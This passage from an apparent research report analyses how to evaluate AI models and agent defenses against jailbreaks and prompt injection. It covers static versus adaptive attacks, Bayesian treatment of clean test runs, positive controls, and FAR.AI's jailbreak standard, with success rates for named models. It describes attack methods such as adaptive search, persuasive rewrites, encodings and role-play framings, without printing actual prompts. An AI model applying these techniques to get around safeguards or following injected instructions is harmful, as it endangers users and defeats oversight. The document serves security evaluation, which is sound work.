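Franco also used an attack that rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive, without looking at any responses. Like the hidden-response prompts, the rewritten requests could go into a fixed corpus. They succeeded on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8 but only 0.42% to Fable 5, about a twelfth of the adaptive search's rate. On the newer Fable 5.1 they succeeded on 7.63%, close to the adaptive search's 8.75%, though Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may have affected its results. A corpus of new, persuasive prompts would therefore have shown the risk from adaptive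 attacks fairly accurately for Fable 5.1 but greatly understated it for Fable 5, and a tester couldn't have known in advance which result to expect.

Testers can also store the attacks that an adaptive search finds and reuse them in later tests. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and sent each one once to Llama with the same defense. Only 7% worked. Such a corpus may be useful for checking later versions of the system it came from, but on a different model it would produce a low success rate that is little help in predicting how often a new search would succeed.

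### Defenses that held up

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* trains an agent to check, before each action, whether the action follows from what the user asked. On the small model Qwen3-4B, stored attacks succeeded 2.90% of the time on average and adaptive ones 2.92%. The success rate for stored attacks therefore appears to have been accurate in this case.

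However, the two figures come from different sets of cases. The static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable on them. This choice should make the adaptive rate higher, so it doesn't explain why the defense did well. But it makes subtracting one rate from the other risky for any defense in the study.

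Comparing a defended and an undefended model on the same cases is safer. In the static tests, PIGuard cut the average success rate from 33.3% to 3.3%. On the 40 adaptive cases, the rate was 32.1% without PIGuard and 33.8% with it, so the filter gave no measurable protection. The new defense reduced the adaptive rate from 32.1% to 2.9%. But these adaptive rates are averages over six attacks, and a real attacker would choose the most successful one. Against the new defense, that attack succeeded on 3 of the 40 cases, or 7.5%, with a two-sided 95% interval that extends to about 20%.

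In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found a case where adapting the attack seemed to make it less effective. They tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can update them as the agent works. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent.

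The adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single template by hand, aimed at the model that updates Progent's rules, and didn't revise it in response to the results. They suspect that the wording meant to get past the rules also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions, and say that the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that followed none of the injected instructions in one of the three groups of tasks, even without a defense. Without that group, the average attack success rate is 38.7% with no defense, 6.4% with Progent under the standard attack, and 4.0% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

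AutoDojo provides a better test of Progent because it does revise its attacks. Across five models, Ma and colleagues measured success rates against Progent of 0.5% to 7.7% for adaptive attacks and 0% to 8.2% for static ones. To save money, they developed the adaptive attacks against a version of Progent that used a cheaper model to update the rules, so an attacker who worked against the real version might do better. Even so, two groups with different attacks and models found that adaptation made little difference. Progent's low static rate seems to have been a much better guide to its adaptive rate than PIGuard's was, but a developer could not have known that from the static rates alone.

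### Whether the attackers in these tests are realistic

Nasr and colleagues allowed their search attack up to 800 queries per case and, when the defense was a filter, access to the filter's confidence score. Somebody who emails a prompt injection to a stranger has neither advantage. Ma and colleagues raise a similar objection. They say that such a test shows whether a defense can be broken in principle, and that their own test is closer to what a deployed system would face.

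Most successful attacks needed far fewer than the 800 queries allowed. Across the 32 pairs, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, and Nasr and colleagues say that the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200. Those medians leave out the cases where the search failed, so they make hard targets look easier than they were. With PIGuard on GPT-5 Mini, the median is 82, but 51% of cases survived all 800 queries. For most other pairs, an attacker would need only a few hours and a modest budget.

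An attacker who can open an account with the same email assistant as the victim can practice by sending injections to their own inbox, so the victim sees only the finished attack. Jailbreakers have to practice where the provider can see them and may suspend their accounts, but they often succeed quickly. More than half of the successes of Franco's adaptive search against Fable 5 came at its first step, when it had little or no feedback to use.

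Detailed feedback also helps attackers less than one might expect. Ma and colleagues gave their attacker only counts of successes, and it still raised the attack success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from 0% to 28%. When they told it why each attempt had failed and showed it the filter's scores, the rate fell to 23.4%, because the attacker focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent was less likely to follow. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition didn't know which agents had defenses, though they could watch the agent's reasoning, which most real attackers can't.

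The objection is stronger when it concerns the size of the increase. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for an adaptive attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which had a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Which rate matters depends on how many attempts the attacker can make before somebody notices. A company whose internal agent runs on an unusual setup that outsiders can't copy has some reason to focus on the lower figures, especially since so few of Bayoumi and colleagues' attacks worked on a second model. The developer of a public chatbot has much less reason to, because attackers can practice on the product itself.

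## How much a clean run should change belief about security

AgentDojo's stored attack never succeeded against PIGuard or CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini, but only CaMeL also withstood the adaptive attacker. The two clean runs alone gave no reason to trust one defense more than the other. A tester can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a clean run should change their belief about a defense's security, if they can estimate how likely that run was at each possible level of security.

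### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a system is unsafe or acceptable. The odds that it is unsafe are the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable, so a 75% chance corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. After a test, the developer multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result was if the system is unsafe, divided by how probable it was if the system is acceptable:

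$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{acceptable})}$$

Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial succeeds against an unsafe system and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. For a clean run of $n$ independent trials, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

In Kaur's main example, attacks succeed half as often against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. If the two rates are 0.5% and 1%, the acceptable system has a 7.4% chance of a clean run on 520 prompts, and the unsafe one has a 0.5% chance. A clean run is therefore 13.7 times as likely if the system is acceptable, so the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of 13.7. A developer who started with a 75% chance that the system was unsafe should now put that chance at about 18%.

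Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. The table shows how much evidence a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, provides at three rates. The last column gives the number of prompts that would all have to fail to cut the odds tenfold.

| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Evidence in bits | Odds fall by a factor of | Chance of being unsafe, if 50% before | Clean trials needed for a tenfold fall |
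|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 13.7 | 6.8% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 | 1.30 | 43.5% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.04 | 1.03 | 49.4% | 46,049 |

A developer who sees all 520 attacks fail can barely distinguish a true attack success rate of 0.01% from a lower one, because a system with either rate would nearly always pass.

How far the odds that a model is unsafe must fall before release depends on where they start and how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. The odds must then fall to 1 in 100 before release makes sense, which takes 915 clean trials if the unsafe rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

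### Clean runs and single successes

Kaur thinks some researchers go too far when they conclude from problems like these that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, because a benchmark of ordinary size can provide good evidence about common failures. Kaur even finds that a clean run can be stronger evidence than one observed success.

If an unsafe system's attack success rate is twice an acceptable system's, a clean run on 520 prompts shifts the odds that the system is unsafe more than exactly one success does when the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%. At an unsafe rate of 0.2%, a clean run divides those odds by 1.68, while one success multiplies them by only 1.19, because an acceptable system would also produce one fairly often. At 0.1%, one success has the larger effect, multiplying the odds by 1.54, while a clean run divides them by 1.30.

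The comparison is easy to misread at higher rates because the published table gives the size of the evidence but not its direction. Kaur reports that at 1%, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one success, but both results favor the acceptable system. An unsafe system would produce about five successes in 520 trials and an acceptable one two or three, so even one success is fewer than expected from either. Kaur points out that one success favors the unsafe system only below about 0.27%.

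The discussion so far concerns the rate at which attacks from one source succeed. A single confirmed success is far stronger evidence about whether any working attack exists than a clean run is. In Kaur's example, a procedure reports a false success with probability $\varepsilon$, so a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the system can produce the harmful output by about $1/\varepsilon$, or 100 if $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Kaur takes a clean run to leave those odds nearly unchanged however many prompts it contains. That is too strong if some prompts from the source work, since enough trials would eventually find one, but it is right if the working attack lies outside the source. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak can still use it after 520 other prompts have failed.

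### Eight test suites and the assumptions behind the audit

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. Seven have at least 299 items, so a system with a 1% attack success rate would get a clean run on any one of them less than 5% of the time. A system with a 0.1% rate would get a clean run much more often, for example 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. The largest suite has 2,100 items. A clean run on it would lower the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of 2.9 if an unsafe system's attack success rate were 0.1%, and by a factor of 1.1 if it were 0.01%.

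The suites are worse at comparing models. When the true attack success rate drops from 1% to 0.5%, their chance of detecting the improvement ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%. When it drops from 8% to 4%, half of the suites have at least an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Kaur's audit compares the eight suites only by number of items, so it can't show which has the best attacks. Two of the suites don't measure attacks at all. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight to support the same kind of claim.

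The success rates are assumptions too. Kaur based them on published estimates, which are sparse, and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". A developer interpreting a single clean run can partly avoid this problem by deciding what rate would be unacceptable and using that. But whether today's suites are large enough depends entirely on what the rates are. If 100,000 prompts is the most that anyone can run, no clean run can halve the odds when the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur says developers will need evidence other than a clean run for any kind of harm that rare, but doesn't claim that any particular kind is.

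Changing the twofold difference between the unsafe and acceptable rates has a large effect when the rates are high and a small one when they are low. If the unsafe rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 1.7 when the acceptable rate is 0.9%, 13.7 when it is 0.5%, and 186 when it is zero. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, the factor can't exceed 1.7 for any acceptable rate.

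The assumption of independent trials is harder to defend. Suppose the 520 prompts belong to 26 families, and all 20 prompts in a family succeed or fail together. The run then contains only 26 independent trials, and the factor of 13.7 shrinks to 1.14. Kaur discusses this problem, but the figures in bits don't account for it, so they are best read as upper limits on the evidence a clean run of that size could provide at the stated rates.

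### When both hypotheses predict a clean run

A developer worried about adaptive attackers wants to distinguish a resistant system, which withstands rewritten attacks, from a patched one, which blocks the stored prompts but not new versions of them. The comparison used so far, between a safe system and an unsafe one on which the corpus works more often, is the wrong one for this purpose.

If the patch is complete, both systems score zero on the corpus. Then $q_1 = q_0$, and

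$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n = 1^n = 1$$

A clean run doesn't change the odds that the system was merely patched, for any value of $n$. A developer who was 75% sure of this at the start should still be 75% sure after a million clean trials.

On GPT-5 Mini, Nasr and colleagues measured a 0% success rate for static attacks with no defense and with each of seven defenses. These results don't distinguish between the configurations, although the automated search beat some of them much more often than others. Sending the same template to more cases, or adding paraphrases that the model also recognizes, would only have produced more failed attacks.

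Running more prompts of the same kind does help show how often that kind works. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates of at most 0.2% in campaigns of 50,000 static attempts, which disguised requests by encoding them, splitting them up or wrapping them in templates. The study treats this as strong evidence that such disguises alone no longer work on leading models, which is reasonable for the disguises it tried. But adaptive attacks on the same two models succeeded far more often. A run of that size can be very strong evidence that these disguises rarely work, though it is almost no help in telling whether a model is resistant or merely patched.

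In practice, a developer doesn't know beforehand whether a vulnerable system is patched against the corpus. Let $s$ be the share of vulnerable systems on which no prompt in the corpus works. Those systems always pass, so a vulnerable system passes with probability at least $s$. A resistant system passes with probability at most 1. Therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{clean run}\mid\text{vulnerable})}{P(\text{clean run}\mid\text{resistant})} \ge s$$

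and a clean run can never lower the odds by more than a factor of $1/s$. If half of all vulnerable systems are fully patched, the most a clean run can do is halve the odds, whether the corpus contains 500 prompts or five million.

Nasr and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of $s$ for one stored attack. Their search showed all 32 pairs of model and defense to be vulnerable by most standards, yet the stored attack scored 0% on 12 of them. That puts $s$ at 37.5%, so a clean run on this attack can lower the odds of vulnerability by a factor of at most 2.7. Since most of the defenses they attacked turned out to be weak, a developer might reasonably start with a 90% probability that a new one is vulnerable. A clean run would then lower that probability to 77% at best.

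The estimate is crude because eight of the 12 zeros come from one model and AgentDojo's attack is a single template. A varied corpus of recent attacks should have a smaller $s$, because fewer vulnerable systems would resist all of it. For an old public corpus, $s$ probably rises as developers train on the prompts. Adding kinds of attack that current systems haven't seen should therefore make a clean run stronger evidence of security than adding more examples of familiar ones.

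### Positive controls

A clean run on the target can't show how often the corpus would have succeeded against an unsafe system, so the tester has to get $q_1$ from another source. One option is to test a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable, with the same prompts, settings and judge. Kaur says laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their attacks work on them.

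If attacks succeed on the control, the prompts are reaching the model intact and the judge can recognize at least some successes. In *AgentDyn*, for example, the default template succeeded against undefended GPT-4o in 37.8% of cases, so a near-zero rate on another model isn't simply the result of broken software.

The success rate on the control may not be the right $q_1$ for the target. Suppose a corpus succeeds in 20% of trials on an old model and in none of 100 trials on a new one. With $q_1$ = 20% and $q_0$ = 0, the odds fall by a factor of nearly five billion, which all but rules out that the new model is as weak as the old one against these prompts. But the new model could still be patched against them and weak elsewhere. The 20% doesn't apply to that case, because the old model was never patched.

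To find out whether the corpus can detect a patched system, the tester needs a patched system as a control, such as a model that withstands the stored prompts but is known to fail against an adaptive search. GPT-5 Mini could serve as the control for AgentDojo's stored attack, which succeeds against it 0% of the time. That makes $q_1$ zero, so the developer learns before testing anything else that a clean run can't settle this question.

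Kaur also worries that a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual. A control model that doesn't do this would make the procedure look more sensitive than it is.

### Testing the target without its defense

A developer who wants to credit a defense with a low attack success rate also needs to test the same model without the defense. Ma and colleagues tested defenses on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the stored attack succeeded in only 1 of 389 cases (0.3%) without any defense. They say that every defense on such a model "inherits a near-perfect static score" whether or not it contributes anything. At a rate of 1 in 389, a defense that did nothing would still have about a 37% chance of a clean run over 389 cases.

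On GPT-4o-mini, the stored attack succeeded 58.6% of the time with no defense. With a useless defense, five independent attempts would all fail only about 1% of the time, so the 389 failed attacks against PIGuard are overwhelming evidence that it blocks that attack. They are not evidence that it blocks a rewritten one. An undefended control shows only whether the defense made a difference to the attacks in the corpus.

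Researchers sometimes test defenses on older models. *AgentDyn* focuses on four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because newer models were probably trained on widely used attack templates. Using older models makes the effect of a defense visible, but a developer who plans to deploy the defense on a newer model has to assume it works the same way there.

A single attack success rate without the defense, averaged over a whole benchmark, may not be enough to interpret a clean run. In Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent, the standard attack succeeded without the defense 58% of the time in a messaging application, 19% in banking and never in an office workspace. The attacks that failed against Progent in the workspace are therefore no evidence that it works, and averaging the three rates makes the defense look better tested than it was.

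An attack can also fail because the agent isn't capable of doing what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete the task when its user asks for it, a failed injection of that task isn't evidence of security.

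The defense itself may make the task impossible. In *AgentDyn*, CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero on all four main models, but the agents also completed none of their users' tasks. CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, and these tasks require the agent to adjust as it goes. The zeros are accurate, since an agent that gets nothing done is hard to exploit, but they don't show that CaMeL can tell an attacker's instructions from legitimate ones. Testing the defended agent without an attack reveals this problem, while testing a vulnerable control model or an undefended one would not.

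Control results also go out of date. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini at first followed an unauthorized instruction in every trial, and that a defensive prompt cut this to 1%. In later tests, the rate without any defense was 0%. The researchers couldn't determine whether the provider had changed the model, had routed requests differently, or whether their own mix of test conditions was responsible. A developer who tested the defense then and compared the result with the old figure of 100% would have credited the defense with a drop that happened without it. The model still made the dangerous tool call in 41.4% of trials on a more varied set of prompts, so it hadn't become generally safe. Testers should run the controls at the same time as the main test to avoid crediting a defense for other changes.

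### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

An adaptive attack can distinguish a patched system from a resistant one because it succeeds more often against the patched one. In Kaur's invented example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. With a fixed corpus and an unsafe rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean trials.

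As with confidence bounds, the whole campaign counts as one trial, because its messages aren't independent. A search that starts with a bad idea may use all its messages on variations of it. Counting a failed campaign of 100 messages as 100 trials would lower the odds by a factor of $9^{100}$, far more than one campaign can justify.

A larger budget makes each campaign more powerful but doesn't add trials, so $q_1$ rises while $n$ stays at one. For example, when Ma and colleagues let their attacker revise each injection over twelve rounds instead of two, its success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini rose from 26.0% to 30.8%.

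Independent restarts add trials and can greatly raise an attack's success rate. Nasr and colleagues say that the results of their search vary a lot between runs and that several independent runs would probably do much better than one. Hofer and colleagues report a success rate of about 5% for their automated attack on GPT-5, but at least one of four independent attempts succeeded in 30% of cases. Four attempts that each worked 5% of the time could reach 20% at most, so the two figures must count success somewhat differently. A developer who ran the attack once and saw it fail would have had a poor idea of how often four attempts would succeed.

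A failed campaign is only this strong as evidence if the campaign distinguishes unsafe systems from acceptable ones. The campaign in Kaur's second example succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones. Five failures of that campaign lower the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of 7.6, less than a single failure of the first campaign does. A high success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough. The success rate against acceptable systems, $q_0$, also matters, and it is harder to measure because the tester would need systems already known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for $q_0$, which gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

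Nasr and colleagues maintain that no experiment can prove a defense robust and that it can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Failed campaigns can still count as evidence. Three independent failures of Kaur's first campaign would lower the odds that the defense is broken by a factor of 729, which would be a good reason to change one's mind, though not proof. However, the 90% and 10% rates used in this calculation are made up, and a real campaign may be much weaker than its designers hope.

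Adaptive attacks need positive controls as much as stored prompts do. Hofer and colleagues found that a model used to write the attacks may refuse because of its own safety training. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist stored prompt injections, also tried a program that learns to write new injections from its successful ones. For most combinations of model and defense, the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers didn't count these failures as evidence of robustness. The failures would have been some evidence if the same program, with the same settings and budget, had regularly beaten a comparable system known to be vulnerable.

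## Which claims a clean run supports and how to state them

The view that an experiment can break a defense but never prove it sound is older than language models. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. His example was a machine that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Checking all $2^{54}$ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years at the speeds of the time. One wrong answer would prove the machine faulty, but a tester who saw only right answers would have left nearly all the multiplications unchecked.

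Cormac Herley similarly argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. He concluded that nobody can refute the claim that a particular defense is necessary. Refuting "a chatbot without this filter is insecure" would require a chatbot that lacks the filter and is known to be secure. New attacks therefore give developers reasons to add defenses, but developers can't use test results to justify removing one.

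Both arguments hold for the claim that no attack of any kind will work, but a clean run can still support a bounded claim. A test can refute the claim that fewer than 1% of the prompts from this generator work, because if it's false, 299 prompts will probably produce at least one success. A bounded claim also gives developers a way out of Herley's trap, since they have a reason to remove a filter if it makes no difference to the attackers they have named. Kaur compares this with medicine, where early regulators treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, they kept relying on trials but began to require ones large enough to support the claims that companies wanted to make.

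### Five claims from weakest to strongest

A developer whose run is clean can choose among claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What it needs besides the count |
|---|---|
| 1. None of these prompts worked in this run. | Evidence that the prompts reached the target intact, and a judge tested on known successes |
| 2. Prompts that once worked on this system no longer do. | A record of the earlier successes, and enough new responses to rule out luck |
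| 3. The success rate for a defined source of prompts is below a stated bound. | A random sample from that source, a number of trials chosen in advance, and an allowance for successes the judge misses |
| 4. Attackers limited to that source will rarely succeed. | The number of attempts they make, how they choose prompts, and a reason to think the source is up to date |
| 5. The system is robust. | A threat model, and evidence about attackers who adapt |

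The second claim is natural for a developer who has just patched a list of reported jailbreaks, but a single response to each prompt may not support it. Suppose a prompt worked 10% of the time before the patch. Even if the patch did nothing, five responses would all be refusals 59% of the time. It takes 29 consecutive refusals to bring that chance below 5%.

The difference between the third and fourth claims is easy to miss because both concern the same prompts. The developer would need about 5,840 clean trials, not 520, to be 95% confident that an attacker who draws 100 fresh prompts from the source has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

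More trials won't support the fifth claim, because they help only with premise B, that there were enough trials to show a low rate.

### Rewriting a misleading sentence

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence: "Our model blocked all 520 attacks in testing, showing that it is secure against jailbreaks." The first half makes claim 1 and the second half jumps to claim 5. An accurate version, with invented details, might read:

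> On November 14, 2026, testers drew 520 prompts at random from version 3 of the company's jailbreak archive and sent each one once to the October 30 release of the model. The model ran with its default system prompt and randomness setting, and the content filter was on. The automated judge, which had caught 90% of known successes in an earlier check, flagged none of the 520 responses. After correcting for missed successes, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 0.64% for prompts from that archive, with one response per prompt. The test did not include attackers who revise their prompts.

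This is claim 3, and it depends on the prompts having been drawn at random. If the testers had picked them by hand, they could report zero successful attacks but not the bound. Because the draw was random, similarity among the prompts doesn't weaken the bound, as long as the developer applies it only to the archive.

These details are worth reporting because any of them can matter. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic discloses that some results in its earlier cards were mislabeled. The security company Gray Swan had run tests that were labeled "without thinking", meaning without the model's extended reasoning, but a changed default setting had left the reasoning on. Anthropic could correct the labels because somebody had checked the settings.

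The measured success rate depends just as much on the judge. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), apparently an earlier version of Franco's study, counted an attack as successful if at least two of three judges agreed, and reported that an adaptive search succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests. Franco required four of five judges to agree and reported 8.52%. The stricter rule probably accounts for much of the difference.

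A developer may prefer to publish a grade or an index that combines many tests, because readers find it easier to understand, but the raw counts should appear alongside it. Rescoring or aggregating the results can easily hide some of the evidence in them and, as Kaur points out, cannot add any.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

One test comes close to meeting the requirements for claim 3. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with results for leading models. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, mostly from public sources. They adapted these because developers often patch against the exact wording of a public prompt. The blocks combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, which the researchers call variants.

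The test used 1,500 variants, all static attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The test ran in three stages, to avoid spending money on hopeless variants, and covered each model separately in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

1. Each variant carried eight harmful requests in a domain and advanced if it worked on at least four.
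2. The survivors carried 24 different requests and advanced if they worked on at least half.
3. The remaining variants carried all 72 requests in the domain. Any that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
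| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues state this asymmetry in their conclusion. A model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art security, because other developers already stop these attacks, but one that meets it may still be insecure. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the findings aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is a fair caution about what one successful attack proves, but it applies less to 18 attacks that each worked on most requests for help with weapons or hacking.

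For each of the two models that passed, 1,000 random variants included no universal jailbreaks, so the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the program's variants are universal jailbreaks by FAR.AI's scoring. If all 100 million variants were equally likely to be drawn, up to about 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. The expert variants aren't a random sample, so they support no such bound, but they show how much the rate depends on the source of the variants. Gemini's rate was 1.8% for random variants and 46% for expert ones.

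Scoring errors make the zero results somewhat weaker evidence of robustness. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed them at random, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology, where the judge missed a third, even a variant that worked every time would score only about 67% on average. Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models, possibly in part because of these misses. But expert variants did reach the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be the only reason, and the judge presumably misses fewer of the most blatant answers. For the best-defended models, the judge's miss rate is unknown, because the researchers' final labels included no real successes among the 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that they checked by hand.

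Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that search for a weakness by querying the target repeatedly, because these would have cost too much at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stall. The missing tests therefore matter most for the two models that passed.

### What a lower bound on the attacker's cost means

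FAR.AI also expresses its results in dollars. The estimate assumes an attacker who picks variants at random, tries each on eight requests, and tests the promising ones on about 100 requests until one proves reliable. The expected cost is roughly the price of one request, times the average number of requests per variant, times the number of variants the attacker must try. The estimate is higher if the successful variants are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

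When no variant works, the formula divides by zero. FAR.AI then follows the rule of three and replaces the zero with a 3, as if about three of the tested variants had worked. This gives a cost of $14,200, which FAR.AI describes as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists.

That description is too strong. The formula gives an average, and some attackers would succeed much sooner. If 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average, but roughly one in four would succeed within the first 100. The figure also applies only to someone who searches this pool at random, and the results for Gemini suggest that a skilled person would need far fewer tries. Nor can the figure be used to rank the models that passed. FAR.AI gives the same figure for every model and domain where random search found nothing, including biology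 for Grok 4.5, so it mainly reflects the size of the test.

FAR.AI's description of its $58 figure for Grok 4.5 also needs correcting. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes it as the cost of an attack that worked in every domain tested, but in the technical report it is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. No variant reached the threshold against Grok 4.5 in biology.

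FAR.AI sent developers an unredacted version of its report so that they could improve their defenses. That was responsible, but it means a later model may pass the same test because its developer patched these particular combinations.

Other organizations have tested newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using private prompts. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, since an attack can work once without being universal. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines a test of common jailbreak techniques with tests of whether models answer harmless requests, so a model can't get a good score by refusing everything.

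### How developers report attack tests

Some developers have moved away from fixed corpora, at least for prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 warns that static benchmarks "can provide a false sense of security" and cites Nasr and colleagues. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, where researchers keep running adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini. Elsewhere, practice is mixed. OpenAI used a model to generate the direct jailbreaks in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, and xAI's card for Grok 4.20 relied on stored templates.

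Anthropic's coding test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The card gives both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios in which at least one does, so readers can see how the result depends on which is counted. For Claude Sonnet 5 without thinking, 0.15% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in four of the 40 scenarios, or 10%.

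Shade is only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the new ones, so it may be out of date, just as a stored prompt may be. Anthropic also published results for a newer version of Shade that Gray Swan trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of successful attempts, with the number of scenarios beaten in brackets, for models without Anthropic's additional defenses against prompt injection.

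| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, with thinking | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5, with thinking | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without thinking | 0.15% (4 of 40) | 40.30% (40 of 40) |

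Both tests used the same models and scenarios, but Opus 5 looked much harder to attack than Fable 5.1 in the first and much easier in the second. A developer who had seen only the older results for Sonnet 5 could have claimed that the model withstood nearly all adaptive attacks. Anthropic considers the newer attacker unrealistically strong, because it had trained on the test scenarios and real attackers don't usually know their target so well. Even so, the results show how much a low adaptive success rate can depend on the attacker.

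In the same test, none of the newer attacker's attempts succeeded in the 2,826 cases where Fable 5.1 answered, but those cases aren't a random sample of the attacks. A classifier that looks for cybersecurity content had sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among those requests. The attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been the weaker ones. Since either model may answer a user who encounters an attack, the relevant figures for the whole system are 56.87% without the additional defenses and 12.80% with them.

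Anthropic's browser test is static. It uses attacks that professional red-teamers wrote and that worked on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic sent each attack ten times to newer models, across 110 environments. With the product's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.27% if each of the 1,100 attempts counts as a trial, or 2.7% if each environment does. Counting environments is safer. Without the safeguards, attacks had succeeded in only ten environments, so most of the evidence that the safeguards help comes from those ten.

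After an earlier result of this kind, the technology news site The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack had succeeded in 129 scenarios, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 2.3%. In Anthropic's later test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven of 110 environments without safeguards and in none with them. Calling the problem "solved" is a version of claim 5, although Opus 5 may well be very hard to attack in a browser when the safeguards are on.

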